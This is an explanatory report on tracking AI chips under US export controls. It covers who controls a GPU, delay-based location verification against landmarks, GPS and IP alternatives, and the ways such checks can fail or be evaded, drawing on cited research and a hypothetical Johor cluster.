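# Chip location checks and ownership registries as evidence of who controls AI chips

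## What does it mean to control a GPU?

Location verification and chip registries are two proposed tools for tracking AI chips after their sale. An AI chip is a high-end processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that companies such as Nvidia and AMD sell for training and running AI models in data centres. Location verification is any method that lets an outside party check where a chip is without relying on the holder's word. The best-known method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a signal from a server at a known location, since a fast reply means the chip is near the server. A chip registry lists individual chips by identifier and records each chip's owner and usually its location.

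Interest in chip location checks and ownership registries comes largely from the United States, which restricts who may have the chips and often cannot tell who has them once they are abroad. Telling who has a chip is hard partly because a landlord, an owner, a lender, a cloud company and several layers of customers can each have some power over it.

### Why the holder matters

Training a model means feeding it large quantities of data and adjusting it over and over, which takes a vast amount of arithmetic. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, count it this way:

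computing done = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip that went on sale in 2022, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A 2023 US executive order, in force until January 2025, required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations to the government. If an H100 sustains 40% of its peak speed, it would need about 8,000 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 4,000 would need about two years, and finishing in three months would take about 32,000 chips. For a run a tenth as large, 4,000 chips could finish in about ten weeks.

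The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, has restricted these chips since 7 October 2022 (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). BIS gives a military reason for the restrictions in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), where it wrote that China uses such chips to speed up military decisions and to improve calculations for nuclear weapons and advanced missiles.

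The controls require a company to get a licence from BIS before sending a controlled chip to certain countries. A foreign company also needs a licence if it later re-exports the chip or passes it to someone else in the same country. Wherever the chip is going, a licence is required to supply any company that has its headquarters in China, or whose ultimate parent, the firm at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters there. Supplying a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore requires a licence. The same rule applies to headquarters in Macau or any country in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo.

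Chips that require an export licence can sometimes still be exported legally. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began to judge applications to send certain chips to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). One condition in the text published for the Federal Register is that the receiving company screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips.

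For a long time, export controls mostly did not cover remote access, which means using a chip over a network without possessing it. BIS advised in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, and it repeated the advice in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy without a licence. The 2025 guidance made an exception on paper, warning that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

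The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed the gap on 19 November 2026. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the restricted countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000, added up across one data centre or several linked ones. TPP is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 990 × 16, or 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt, so whether a supplier needs a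 licence can depend on what the chips compute as well as whom they compute for.

The November rule also requires a licence for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS regards as having a higher risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier meets certain reporting conditions.

### Diversion

Diversion means moving a chip to a place or user that its export terms forbid. Smuggling is a straightforward example. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers stood in for the missing machines during inspections.

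A forbidden user can also gain access to a chip without anyone moving it. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines an in-country transfer as a change in end use or end user, so a new user alone can count as a transfer. The November rule covers a data centre that begins renting to Chinese companies long after its chips arrived. Once the volume passes the threshold, whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, must get a licence.

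### Seven roles in one cluster

In a hypothetical example, a Singapore company holds title to a cluster of 4,000 AI chips in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. It bought the chips with a loan, and the bank may take them if the company stops paying. A cloud firm runs the servers in a building that belongs to someone else, and rents the whole cluster to a Malaysian subsidiary of a firm based in another country. The subsidiary lets a software start-up use 500 of the chips and takes instructions from its parent about the rest.

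| Role | Party in the Johor cluster | Power over the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Host of the building | A Malaysian data-centre company | Can withdraw space, electricity and cooling |
| Legal owner | The Singapore company | Can sell the chips, within the terms of the loan and the contracts |
| Lender with a claim on the chips | A bank | Can seize them if the owner defaults |
| Operator | The cloud firm | Runs the servers and decides who may use them |
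| Tenant | The Malaysian subsidiary | Runs programs on the chips and can sublet them |
| Tenant's customer | The start-up | Runs its own programs on 500 chips |
| Beneficial controller | The subsidiary's foreign parent | Decides what the subsidiary uses the chips for |

If the chips were H100s, the cluster would come to about 63 million TPP, five times the November threshold. Whether the threshold applies depends on the last row of the table, particularly where the parent has its headquarters.

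Several of these parties can stop the work. The host can cut the power, the operator can close an account, and the bank can repossess the machines after a default, but these powers don't let them choose what the chips compute. The beneficial controller is the person, firm or state that ultimately makes that choice, regardless of who is named in the documents. In Johor, the beneficial controller is a company that may never have physically handled the servers.

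The cloud firm has physical possession of the machines, so one could argue that it controls them more than the tenant does. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) supports this argument by distinguishing legal sovereignty, which rests on jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, which depends on visibility, authority to control and the ability to run the system reliably. The cloud firm has much of the operational kind. But the fear behind the export rules is that a particular company or army will get a model out of the chips, and a cloud firm that rents out capacity and never looks at the work has little say in that beyond a veto. The veto is still valuable to a regulator, who can order the cloud firm to use it, provided that somebody first works out who the tenant is acting for.

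The same company often fills all of these roles. A large technology company may own its chips, run them and train its own models on them in its own building, so correctly identifying who fills one role identifies who fills the others. The roles can also be split between companies in ways that records of corporate ownership would not show. For example, a customer that pays for years of capacity in advance may dictate how an unrelated company uses its chips, without owning a share in that company.

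Real arrangements in Johor have resembled the invented one. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) describes the state as Malaysia's leading data-centre hub and reports that Chinese firms had turned to South-east Asia to lease computing power they could not import. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL. Speedmatrix's parent company, Megaspeed, is in Singapore. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) describes billions of dollars in refundable deposits involving Alibaba's Singapore unit, based on internal records that Reuters reviewed.

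SoyaCincau's *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs* (2026) reports that YTL's power company denies helping China to obtain the chips and says it complies with Malaysian law and US trade controls. Even if a host's account of its own conduct is accurate, it may not show who is using the machines in its data centre. The only control a host has is to cut ties with a customer. Another data-centre company, DayOne, did this with Speedmatrix after the United States blacklisted the firm, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

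### Four questions and their evidence

An inspector can check a GPU's physical location by visiting the racks and reading serial numbers, following the shipping papers, or having a trusted server time the chip's replies. Ownership is a matter of legal title, and the evidence for it is documents such as sale contracts, invoices, loan agreements, and perhaps an entry in a registry.

The most useful records for establishing who uses a GPU are the operator's rental contracts, bills and logs of which account had which servers. Governments do not necessarily see them. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that the country was considering a law to let the government monitor data-centre operations, including the use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The operator's records can also be incomplete. In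 the invented cluster, its logs would show the subsidiary's account but might not mention the start-up.

The evidence of who decides is the most scattered, and includes share registers, board appointments, the source of the rent money and messages in which one company gives another orders. Much of this is private, and the public part may be spread across several countries. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed alone had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets.

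Researchers draw similar distinctions. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists verifying a chip's location and verifying its workload as separate unsolved problems. Avellar and Grunewald divide checks into those on location, end users and end use. They rate timing-based location checks as highly effective and stricter customer checks as moderately effective, based on their own judgement rather than trials. These ratings cover different tasks, so a highly rated location check cannot replace a customer check.

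The gap between where data centres are and who operates them can be measured, at least roughly. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines public information on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects, or 48% when weighted by investment, which the study uses as a proxy for computing capacity. The projects' locations alone would not have shown that US companies operated any of them. The researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects. Their data come from news articles, government announcements and industry reports up to 2024, so a government with legal powers could presumably identify more. Still, operators are among the easier parties to identify, whereas tenants rarely announce their leases.

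### A test for evidence

Suppose there are two versions of the Johor cluster, identical except that the subsidiary's parent is in Japan in one and in China in the other. Evidence helps identify the controller only if it would tend to differ between the two versions. In both, a location reading would show 4,000 chips in Johor, the title would name the same Singapore company, and the operator's logs would name the same subsidiary.

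Probability theory puts the test in one line:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the parent is Chinese ÷ chance of it if the parent is Japanese)

Suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the parent is Chinese rather than Japanese. A correct location reading is equally likely in either case, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however precise the reading is. The investigator then finds rent payments from a bank account in China. If such payments turn up in 60% of clusters with a Chinese parent and 5% of those with a Japanese parent (these figures, like the cluster, are invented), the likelihood ratio is 12. The odds rise to 3 to 1, or a 75% chance that the parent is Chinese.

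How much a location check shows about who controls a chip depends on which possibilities the investigator is comparing. If the investigator is worried that someone has shipped the chips to a buyer in Shenzhen, a reliable reading from Johor is strong evidence against it, because chips in Shenzhen could not easily produce that reading. The reading does not help the investigator work out which tenant in Johor controls the chips.

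## How does response time show where a chip is?

No signal travels faster than light, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot answer a server in Singapore as quickly as a chip in Johor can. Delay-based location verification uses this limit to calculate the farthest a chip could be from a trusted server, called a landmark. The landmark sends the chip a message and measures the round-trip time, which is the time until the chip's reply arrives.

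The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested a check of this kind for AI chips in its January 2024 report, *Secure, Governable Chips*. Onni Aarne, who co-wrote that report, worked out the idea at length with Asher Brass in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published that April. Later work on the subject usually starts from Brass and Aarne's report.

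### The challenge and the reply

Network engineers test connections with a ping, a small message that the receiving machine sends straight back. An ordinary ping would not help here, because any computer in Johor could answer it. The landmark has to establish that the reply came from one particular chip. Advanced AI chips can already prove their identity with a secret key stored inside them, a process known as attestation. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe how a location check would use the key. In outline:

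1. The chip opens an encrypted connection to a landmark over the internet.
2. The landmark generates a random number, sends it to the chip as a challenge and notes the time.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature.
4. The landmark notes the time again and checks that the signature belongs to that chip.
5. The landmark converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance, which gives a circle on the map. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

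The random number has to be new each time. Otherwise the holder could record the chip's signature, send the chip to Shenzhen and leave a laptop in Johor to replay the recording. The laptop cannot sign an unpredictable number without the secret key, so the check depends on the key staying inside the chip. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner who managed to copy the key onto a second device could put that device wherever the chip was supposed to be.

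An unsigned, undated plan that shares the title of Brass and Aarne's report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, builds on it with some practical steps. Most GPUs cannot run a network connection, so the server's ordinary processor (CPU) passes messages between the GPU and the landmark. The CPU should be able to relay signatures but not make them. Each landmark times about 20 replies and keeps the shortest time, because network traffic can only delay a message. The timestamps come from the landmark's clock, so the chip's owner gains nothing by changing the server's clock.

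### From milliseconds to kilometres

A round trip has three parts:

round-trip time = time out + processing time + time back

The signal has to cover at least the straight-line distance in each direction. The distance is therefore no more than the signal speed times the time out, and also no more than the signal speed times the time back. Adding these two limits together and halving the result gives:

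distance ≤ (round-trip time − processing time) × signal speed ÷ 2

This holds even if the message goes out by one route and returns by another, since only the total time matters.

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond of round-trip time. In a vacuum, light covers about 300 km per millisecond, which gives a looser limit of 150 km. The vacuum figure is safer because no signal can travel faster than that, whereas a radio or laser link could in principle be faster than fibre.

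The landmark's operator should subtract only the processing time that the chip certainly needs, because subtracting more could make the circle too small. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) warns that a holder could hide extra travel time if processing times vary. The operator can safely subtract nothing, but over fibre this adds 50 km to the circle's radius for every half-millisecond the chip spends on its signature.

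Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a reply from one of the Johor chips after 3 ms. Ignoring processing time, the chip is within 300 km of the landmark if the signal went through fibre, and within 450 km whatever it went through. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A round trip would take at least 26 ms in fibre, or 17 ms in a vacuum, so the chip cannot be in Shenzhen.

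The reply does not prove that the chip is in Johor, because the 300 km circle also includes Singapore, part of the Indonesian island of Sumatra, and the Malaysian peninsula nearly as far north as Kuala Lumpur. If someone drove the chip across the causeway to Singapore, it would still pass the check.

If the reply took 40 ms instead, the fibre circle would have a radius of 4,000 km and include Johor, Shenzhen and Shanghai. The chip might be in Johor on a congested or indirect connection, or it might be in China.

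The method's usefulness varies a lot with geography. A landmark can rule out a place only if the reply arrives before a signal could have reached that place and returned:

| Landmark | Place to rule out | Distance | Time limit in fibre | Time limit in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |
| Osaka | Shanghai | 1,360 km | 13.6 ms | 9.1 ms |
| Seoul | China, across the Yellow Sea | 390 km | 3.9 ms | 2.6 ms |
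| Seoul | North Korea | 38 km | 0.38 ms | 0.25 ms |

The 2024 blog post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* cites a typical round-trip time of 10 ms between two Microsoft data-centre regions in South Korea. In that time a signal could travel 1,000 km through fibre and back, so a landmark in one region could not show that a chip in the other was outside China. South Korea would need landmarks much closer to its chips, and even then a data centre in Seoul could hardly reply fast enough to rule out North Korea.

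The choice of signal speed can determine whether a location check clears an honest buyer. IAPS used real measurements between data centres to compare an honest buyer in Tokyo with a buyer who had resold the chip to a company in Shanghai. At the speed of light in fibre, the Tokyo chip's round-trip time of about 9.3 ms to Osaka puts it within 933 km of Osaka, and so outside China. The Shanghai chip takes about 48.5 ms, so it could be anywhere within 4,848 km, and a regulator would have reason to investigate. At the speed of light in a vacuum, however, the Tokyo chip's circle grows to 1,400 km and reaches Shanghai, so the check no longer clears the honest buyer. Brass and Aarne expected this to happen often under the vacuum bound, perhaps more than half the time. A landmark in Tokyo would help, but it would require one more server.

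### Why a slow reply proves little

Congestion, indirect routes and busy equipment all delay a reply, and the chip's holder can also delay it on purpose. A slow reply therefore does not prove that the chip is far away, but a quick reply proves that it is near because the signal cannot travel faster than light.

Real connections can be so slow that response time is almost meaningless as a measure of distance. IAPS gives an average round-trip time of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a reply over fibre that takes longer than 200 ms could have come from anywhere.

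Landmarks should therefore be in the countries where the chips are supposed to be. A slow reply to a landmark in Shenzhen would not prove that the chip was outside China, since a smuggler could have added the delay. The landmark would reveal a smuggled chip only if the smuggler let the chip reply promptly. Brass and Aarne add that the Chinese military might take over a landmark in China and make it report false times.

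Brass and Aarne propose a cut-off response time for each location. If a reply takes longer, the regulator treats the chip as possibly being in a restricted country. O'Gara and colleagues similarly suggest that regulators assume a chip is in a forbidden place when measurements cannot exclude it. This removes most of the benefit of adding delay, because a smuggler wants the chip to appear to be in Johor, and delay only widens the area where it could be. But the rule also means that honest holders need a connection fast enough to clear their chips.

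A slow reply can still be a useful lead. A well-connected chip in Johor should normally reply to a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds, so a run of 40 ms replies makes it somewhat more likely that the chip is in Shenzhen. How much more likely depends on how often chips that really are in Johor reply this slowly.

### Combining several landmarks

An extra landmark shrinks the area where the chip might be only if its circle excludes part of what is left. Suppose the Johor chip replies to Singapore in 1 ms and to Kuala Lumpur in 4 ms, giving circles of 100 km and 400 km. The Kuala Lumpur circle covers nearly all of the Singapore circle, so it rules out almost nothing, and the chip could still be in Johor, Singapore or the Indonesian island of Batam. The nearest landmark usually narrows the area most, and distinguishing places a few tens of kilometres apart would require replies in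 well under a millisecond.

Researchers had estimated computers' locations from internet delays for two decades before anyone proposed doing so for AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues trace the method of drawing intersecting circles to work published in 2004 and 2007. Other teams used past measurements to map where a computer was most likely to be. Companies already use timed pings to check which country their data is stored in, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*.

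Many of these methods convert time to distance using typical internet speeds instead of the maximum, because messages rarely go in a straight line. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York travels 11,050 km through Stockholm and Munich, although the cities are only about 7,500 km apart. *Location Verification on the Internet* (Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, 2014) cites a typical speed of four-ninths of the speed of light in a vacuum, or about 133 km per millisecond. At that speed, a 3 ms round trip suggests a distance of 200 km, while the fibre bound allows up to 300 km.

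Landmarks can refine the conversion from response time to distance by timing one another, since their true distances are known. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends fitting a curve that about 95% of these measurements fall below. The resulting circle is smaller but no longer a strict limit, because the true distance was greater than the curve allowed for about one measurement in 20. A regulator who wants to accuse somebody of smuggling would do better to rely on the physical bound, and could use the calibrated estimate to choose which chips to investigate first.

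Abdou and colleagues designed their method for websites that must check a user's country, such as streaming and gambling services, and assumed that the user might lie. Three servers form a triangle around the claimed location, and each sends the user's browser a signed timestamp, which the browser must pass on to all three. The servers then treat the delays as lengths. The user forms a triangle with each pair of servers, and the areas of these three triangles add up to the area of the servers' triangle if the user is inside it, or to more if the user is outside.

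A test of this method used about 80 computers in the United States and Canada and 34 different triangles. The method wrongly rejected 2% of users inside a triangle and wrongly accepted 1.1% of those outside. Those error rates are good for separating large regions, but even the smallest triangle covered about 32,000 square kilometres, considerably more than Johor. The test also assumed that users had ordinary internet connections, and a state-backed smuggler might have a better one.

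Sheng and colleagues' *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a more recent method that tolerates a limited number of landmarks reporting false times. It located computers to within 100 km over a large part of the area tested. The unsigned plan cites similar accuracy with 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. That accuracy is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China.

### The H100 prototype and the cost

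Developers have built a basic version of the system for Nvidia's H100 chip, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, as landmarks. This suggests that an operator could rent landmarks instead of building them. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia has since developed its own software that times replies to Nvidia's servers.

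The prototype shows that an H100 can answer a landmark, but not that the method can locate thousands of chips whose holders want to hide them. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page from a group that campaigns for a US bill on location checks, puts the method's accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km), but does not present this as a result from the prototype. A strict 80 km bound would require the round trip through fibre, including processing, to take at most 0.8 ms, so the landmark would have to be very close to the chip.

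Brass and Aarne estimated that setting up the system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. They assumed at most several dozen landmarks. Each would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, though they called these figures extremely tentative. At those prices, 36 landmarks would cost between $270,000 and $810,000 over three years.

IAPS has since raised its estimate considerably, increasing both the number of landmarks and the price of each. Transformer gives the institute's figure as 100 to 500 landmarks at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Avellar and Grunewald use the same annual range and add as much as $1 million for the firmware, the low-level software that chip makers would have to update. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that a network covering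 only the places with the most smuggling could be smaller and cheaper.

Even the higher cost estimate is small compared with the value of the chips. CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024. That is about $36,000 to $50,000 per chip, so the most expensive version of the landmark network would cost about as much each year as 250 to 350 chips.

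### A test on rented GPUs

In June 2026, Alpay and Alpay published detailed measurements of AI chips in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They considered a customer who rents a GPU and wants to check that the provider has supplied the right machine in the right place. Such a customer often has no access to the chip's secret key, so Alpay and Alpay looked for other ways to identify the chip. They tested five rented Nvidia GPUs: a V100, an H200, a B200 and two desktop models, the RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000.

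Alpay and Alpay's program identifies a GPU by measuring how long each of the GPU's processing blocks takes to read from different parts of memory. The pattern of times acts as a fingerprint. On the RTX 5090, the pattern barely changed during six hours at full load. The program also told the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 apart every time, but these are different products. Alpay and Alpay did not test whether it could distinguish two GPUs of the same model, which would matter if a provider swapped one B200 for another. For that, they rely on earlier research.

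The memory timings also showed the type of chip. The V100's memory behaved as a single unit, while the memory in the H200 and B200 was split into two halves, and crossing between them added about 30 clock cycles. A provider that billed for a B200 but supplied a V100 would have trouble reproducing that split.

In the first location test, a machine in Sofia, Bulgaria, timed its own connections to 30 servers at known places, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. Alpay and Alpay then checked whether the circles would exclude decoys, false locations around the world that a dishonest provider might claim. They count nine of 11 decoys as rejected, but their results list only ten, of which Reykjavik wrongly passed. A circle that size would be too big to show that a chip in Singapore was outside China.

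For the B200 and the V100, they reversed the direction of measurement and used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices that volunteers host:

| | B200 | V100 |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 169, one of them discarded | 167 |
| Radius of the smallest circle | 79 km | 298 km |
| Result compared with the declared site | Within 44 km | Within 270 km |
| Decoys rejected | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

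The nearest landmark to the B200 had a round-trip time of 0.79 ms, which at 100 km per millisecond gives the 79 km circle. The V100 had no landmark so close, so its result was less precise. The discarded landmark's reply time was under a millisecond, which is physically impossible from its distant registered position, so that position was evidently wrong. A circle drawn around the wrong place can exclude the chip's true location, so whoever runs the landmarks has to verify their positions too.

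These results are encouraging for country-level checks. Even the V100's 270 km is about a tenth of the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. But the decoy test was fairly easy, at least in the Sofia run, where the decoys included Sydney, Tokyo and New York. Telling one side of a border from the other would be much harder. The 44 km and 270 km distances are also measured from the sites the providers declared, and nobody visited the racks to confirm that the chips were there.

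Another limitation is that the landmarks timed a reply from the server's network port rather than from the GPU. In O'Gara and colleagues' protocol, the landmark times a signature that only the chip can make. Alpay and Alpay instead record the GPU's fingerprint and the network timings in one certificate, which connects the GPU to the location less directly. They consider attestation with a built-in key stronger and present their method as a substitute for GPUs that don't offer it.

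### Satellite positioning and internet addresses

GPS is an alternative to measuring response time and can be accurate to about 3 metres, but its signals often do not get through the walls of a data centre. Civilian GPS signals are also unencrypted, so they are easy to imitate. IAPS cites researchers who built a device to fake them for about $200, and others who steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything.

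A more basic weakness is that the chip, or a receiver next to it, calculates its own position and reports it. A holder who controls the building can feed the receiver false signals or change the report on its way out. With delay-based checks, the landmark makes the measurement, and the holder's equipment only has to respond.

Newer satellite services could make GPS-style checks harder to fake. Galileo, the European Union's system, offers signals with a form of digital signature. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using these signals as a supplement for chips close to a restricted border, where timing is least useful. The owner would have to install an antenna, and the chip might need a secure clock nearby to prevent anyone from recording genuine signals and replaying them later.

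An IP address, the number that identifies a machine's connection to the internet, gives even weaker evidence. Databases link addresses to approximate locations, but someone holding a chip in Shenzhen can send traffic through a virtual private network (VPN) server in Johor and show a Malaysian address. IAPS describes a demonstration of this sort of trick that cost less than $120. A VPN does not help against a timed challenge, because the message still has to travel from Johor to the chip in Shenzhen and back, which delays the reply.

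### Chips in transit or switched off

A landmark can measure a chip's response time only if the chip has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method cannot locate chips while they are on a ship or in a warehouse, which is often when smugglers act. Grunewald told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor, based in a country such as Malaysia, that imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them on to China. The chips may never be switched on in Malaysia.

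If the smuggled chips later run in Shenzhen, they may respond slowly or not at all. But a chip may also fail to respond because it is an unused spare, has broken, or is in a data centre kept off the outside internet for security. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes that owners report events such as resale and decommissioning, so that a regulator could compare a missing response with the owner's explanation.

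The number of chips that stop responding can also be evidence. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where staff had to replace about 0.45% of them each year. At that rate, the Johor cluster of 4,000 would lose about 18 chips a year. If 500 stopped responding in the same week, hardware failure would be an unlikely cause, though a network fault or power cut could explain it.

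Location readings also go out of date. A flight from Singapore to Shenzhen takes about four hours, so a chip that passed a check on Monday could be in China on Tuesday. More frequent checks can detect a move sooner, but only if the chip is running.

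## When can a location reading be wrong?

When a chip that should be in Johor answers a landmark in Singapore within 3 ms, a regulator would like to conclude that the chip is near Singapore, that it is not in China, and that it is the chip the exporter sold. One of these conclusions can be wrong even when another is right. For instance, if somebody has copied the chip's key, the timing may be accurate even though a different device sent the answer.

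| Problem | What the verifier sees | Conclusion that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Slow or indirect route | A late reply from an honest chip | "It is not there" |
| Delay added by the host | Late replies, or readings that fit together badly | "It is not there", and sometimes "it is near here" |
| Reply relayed from elsewhere | A valid signature that arrives somewhat late | "It is near here", if the time limit is loose |
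| Copied key | A prompt reply with a valid signature | "It is this chip" |
| Compromised landmark | A believable but false time | "It is near here" and "it is not there" |
| No answer | Nothing | All of them |

### Late replies

When a chip is where its holder says it is, a late reply makes the reading inconclusive rather than false. The network route often causes the delay. According to the unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips*, internet providers in some countries send domestic traffic abroad and back, and private networks between data centres can add further delay. Landmarks connected directly to the chip holders' internet providers would avoid much of this.

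A holder can also make a reading inconclusive on purpose by delaying every reply. The regulator's cut-off time deals with delays whatever their cause.

Delaying some replies more than others can also shift the estimated position if the verifier looks for the point that best fits all the delays. Extra delay on the replies to one landmark pushes the estimate away from that landmark. According to IAPS, Gill and colleagues showed in 2010 that added delay could move a computer's apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. A verifier who uses each delay only to set a maximum distance from a landmark avoids this error, because the true location stays inside the circle drawn around each landmark at that distance.

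Gondree and Peterson argued in 2013 that such attacks did not affect their method, since they only wanted to confirm that a machine could be in its claimed location. An export regulator also has to exclude other locations. IAPS gives the example of a chip that should be in Gdansk, Poland, but is in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory about 100 km away. A small delay makes the circle of possible locations cover both cities. A landmark in Gdansk could rule out Kaliningrad if the reply arrived within 0.5 ms, because the chip could then be no more than 75 km away, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum.

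### Relayed replies and private lines

A chip in Shenzhen could answer a location check through a machine in Johor that relays the messages. The signature would be genuine, but the detour to Shenzhen and back takes at least 17 ms. A cut-off of 10 ms would therefore catch every such relay and still leave a wide margin for a chip that is actually in Johor, which usually answers in 3 ms.

Cut-offs become risky when the verifier loosens them to accommodate slow but honest chips. Any gap between the cut-off and the fastest honest reply leaves room for a relay:

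distance a relay can hide = signal speed × (cut-off − fastest honest reply) ÷ 2

A verifier must allow some slack for variation in honest reply times, and each millisecond of it leaves room for a relay over about 100 km of fibre. In *5G CATS*, Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) simulated a way to reduce the slack by building a 5G radio into the GPU's package. The radio answers a nearby base station directly, so the reply never passes through the server's software. On ordinary 5G, honest reply times varied so much that the slack was 39 ms, enough for a relay of about 3,900 km. A low-latency form of 5G reduced the slack to 2.6 ms, enough for about 260 km. With this form, the verifier rejected 27% of replies relayed over 150 km and all of those relayed over 300 km.

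The simulation covered one chip in a cell with no other traffic, and Rajaraman and colleagues do not claim that a real cell would perform as well. Their design also requires a private 5G cell at every approved site and new hardware, so it could not check the location of H100s already in use.

A company that rents a private fibre line can make its machines seem closer than they are to methods that assume typical internet speeds, as Gondree and Peterson acknowledged. IAPS roughly estimates the rent of a line between Kaliningrad and Gdansk at $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which is small beside the value of a few hundred AI chips. A regulator worried about private connections has to calculate the maximum distance from the speed of light in fibre or in a vacuum, and accept a larger circle of possible locations.

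### A key outside its chip

If someone copied a chip's secret key onto a machine in Johor, the landmark would receive prompt, valid replies while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Adding more landmarks would not reveal the problem.

It is uncertain how hard it would be to copy a chip's key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the security of the H100's key as unclear. Tee and Happel point out that Nvidia did not design its Confidential Compute system, which uses these keys, to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. A smuggler would have that access for as long as an attack takes. But each chip has its own key, so the smuggler would have to repeat the attack for every chip.

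One defence is to seal the chip and a security processor inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that this would take one or two years to develop, and another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips.

### Recognising a GPU by its hardware

In May 2026, Tee and Happel proposed replacing the key with a fingerprint based on small manufacturing differences between GPUs. Alpay and Alpay's memory timings use a similar idea, but Tee and Happel compared GPUs of the same model, 24 Nvidia H200s rented through the cloud marketplace vast.ai.

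The program makes a GPU's processing blocks race to add one to a shared counter. Slight differences in the hardware affect which block adds first, and the order over many rounds forms the fingerprint. The verifier supplies a number, called a seed, that determines which parts of each block take part and how long they wait, so different seeds produce different fingerprints. The verifier would record fingerprints for many seeds before the chip is sold and use a different one of those seeds for each check, so that the holder could not replay an old answer.

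Tee and Happel ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on each of 24 GPUs, for 480 runs in total. They treated eight of every ten runs as the registered record and the other two as later checks, then matched each check to the closest record. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from two runs raised this to 100% (95% confidence interval: 98.5% to 100%).

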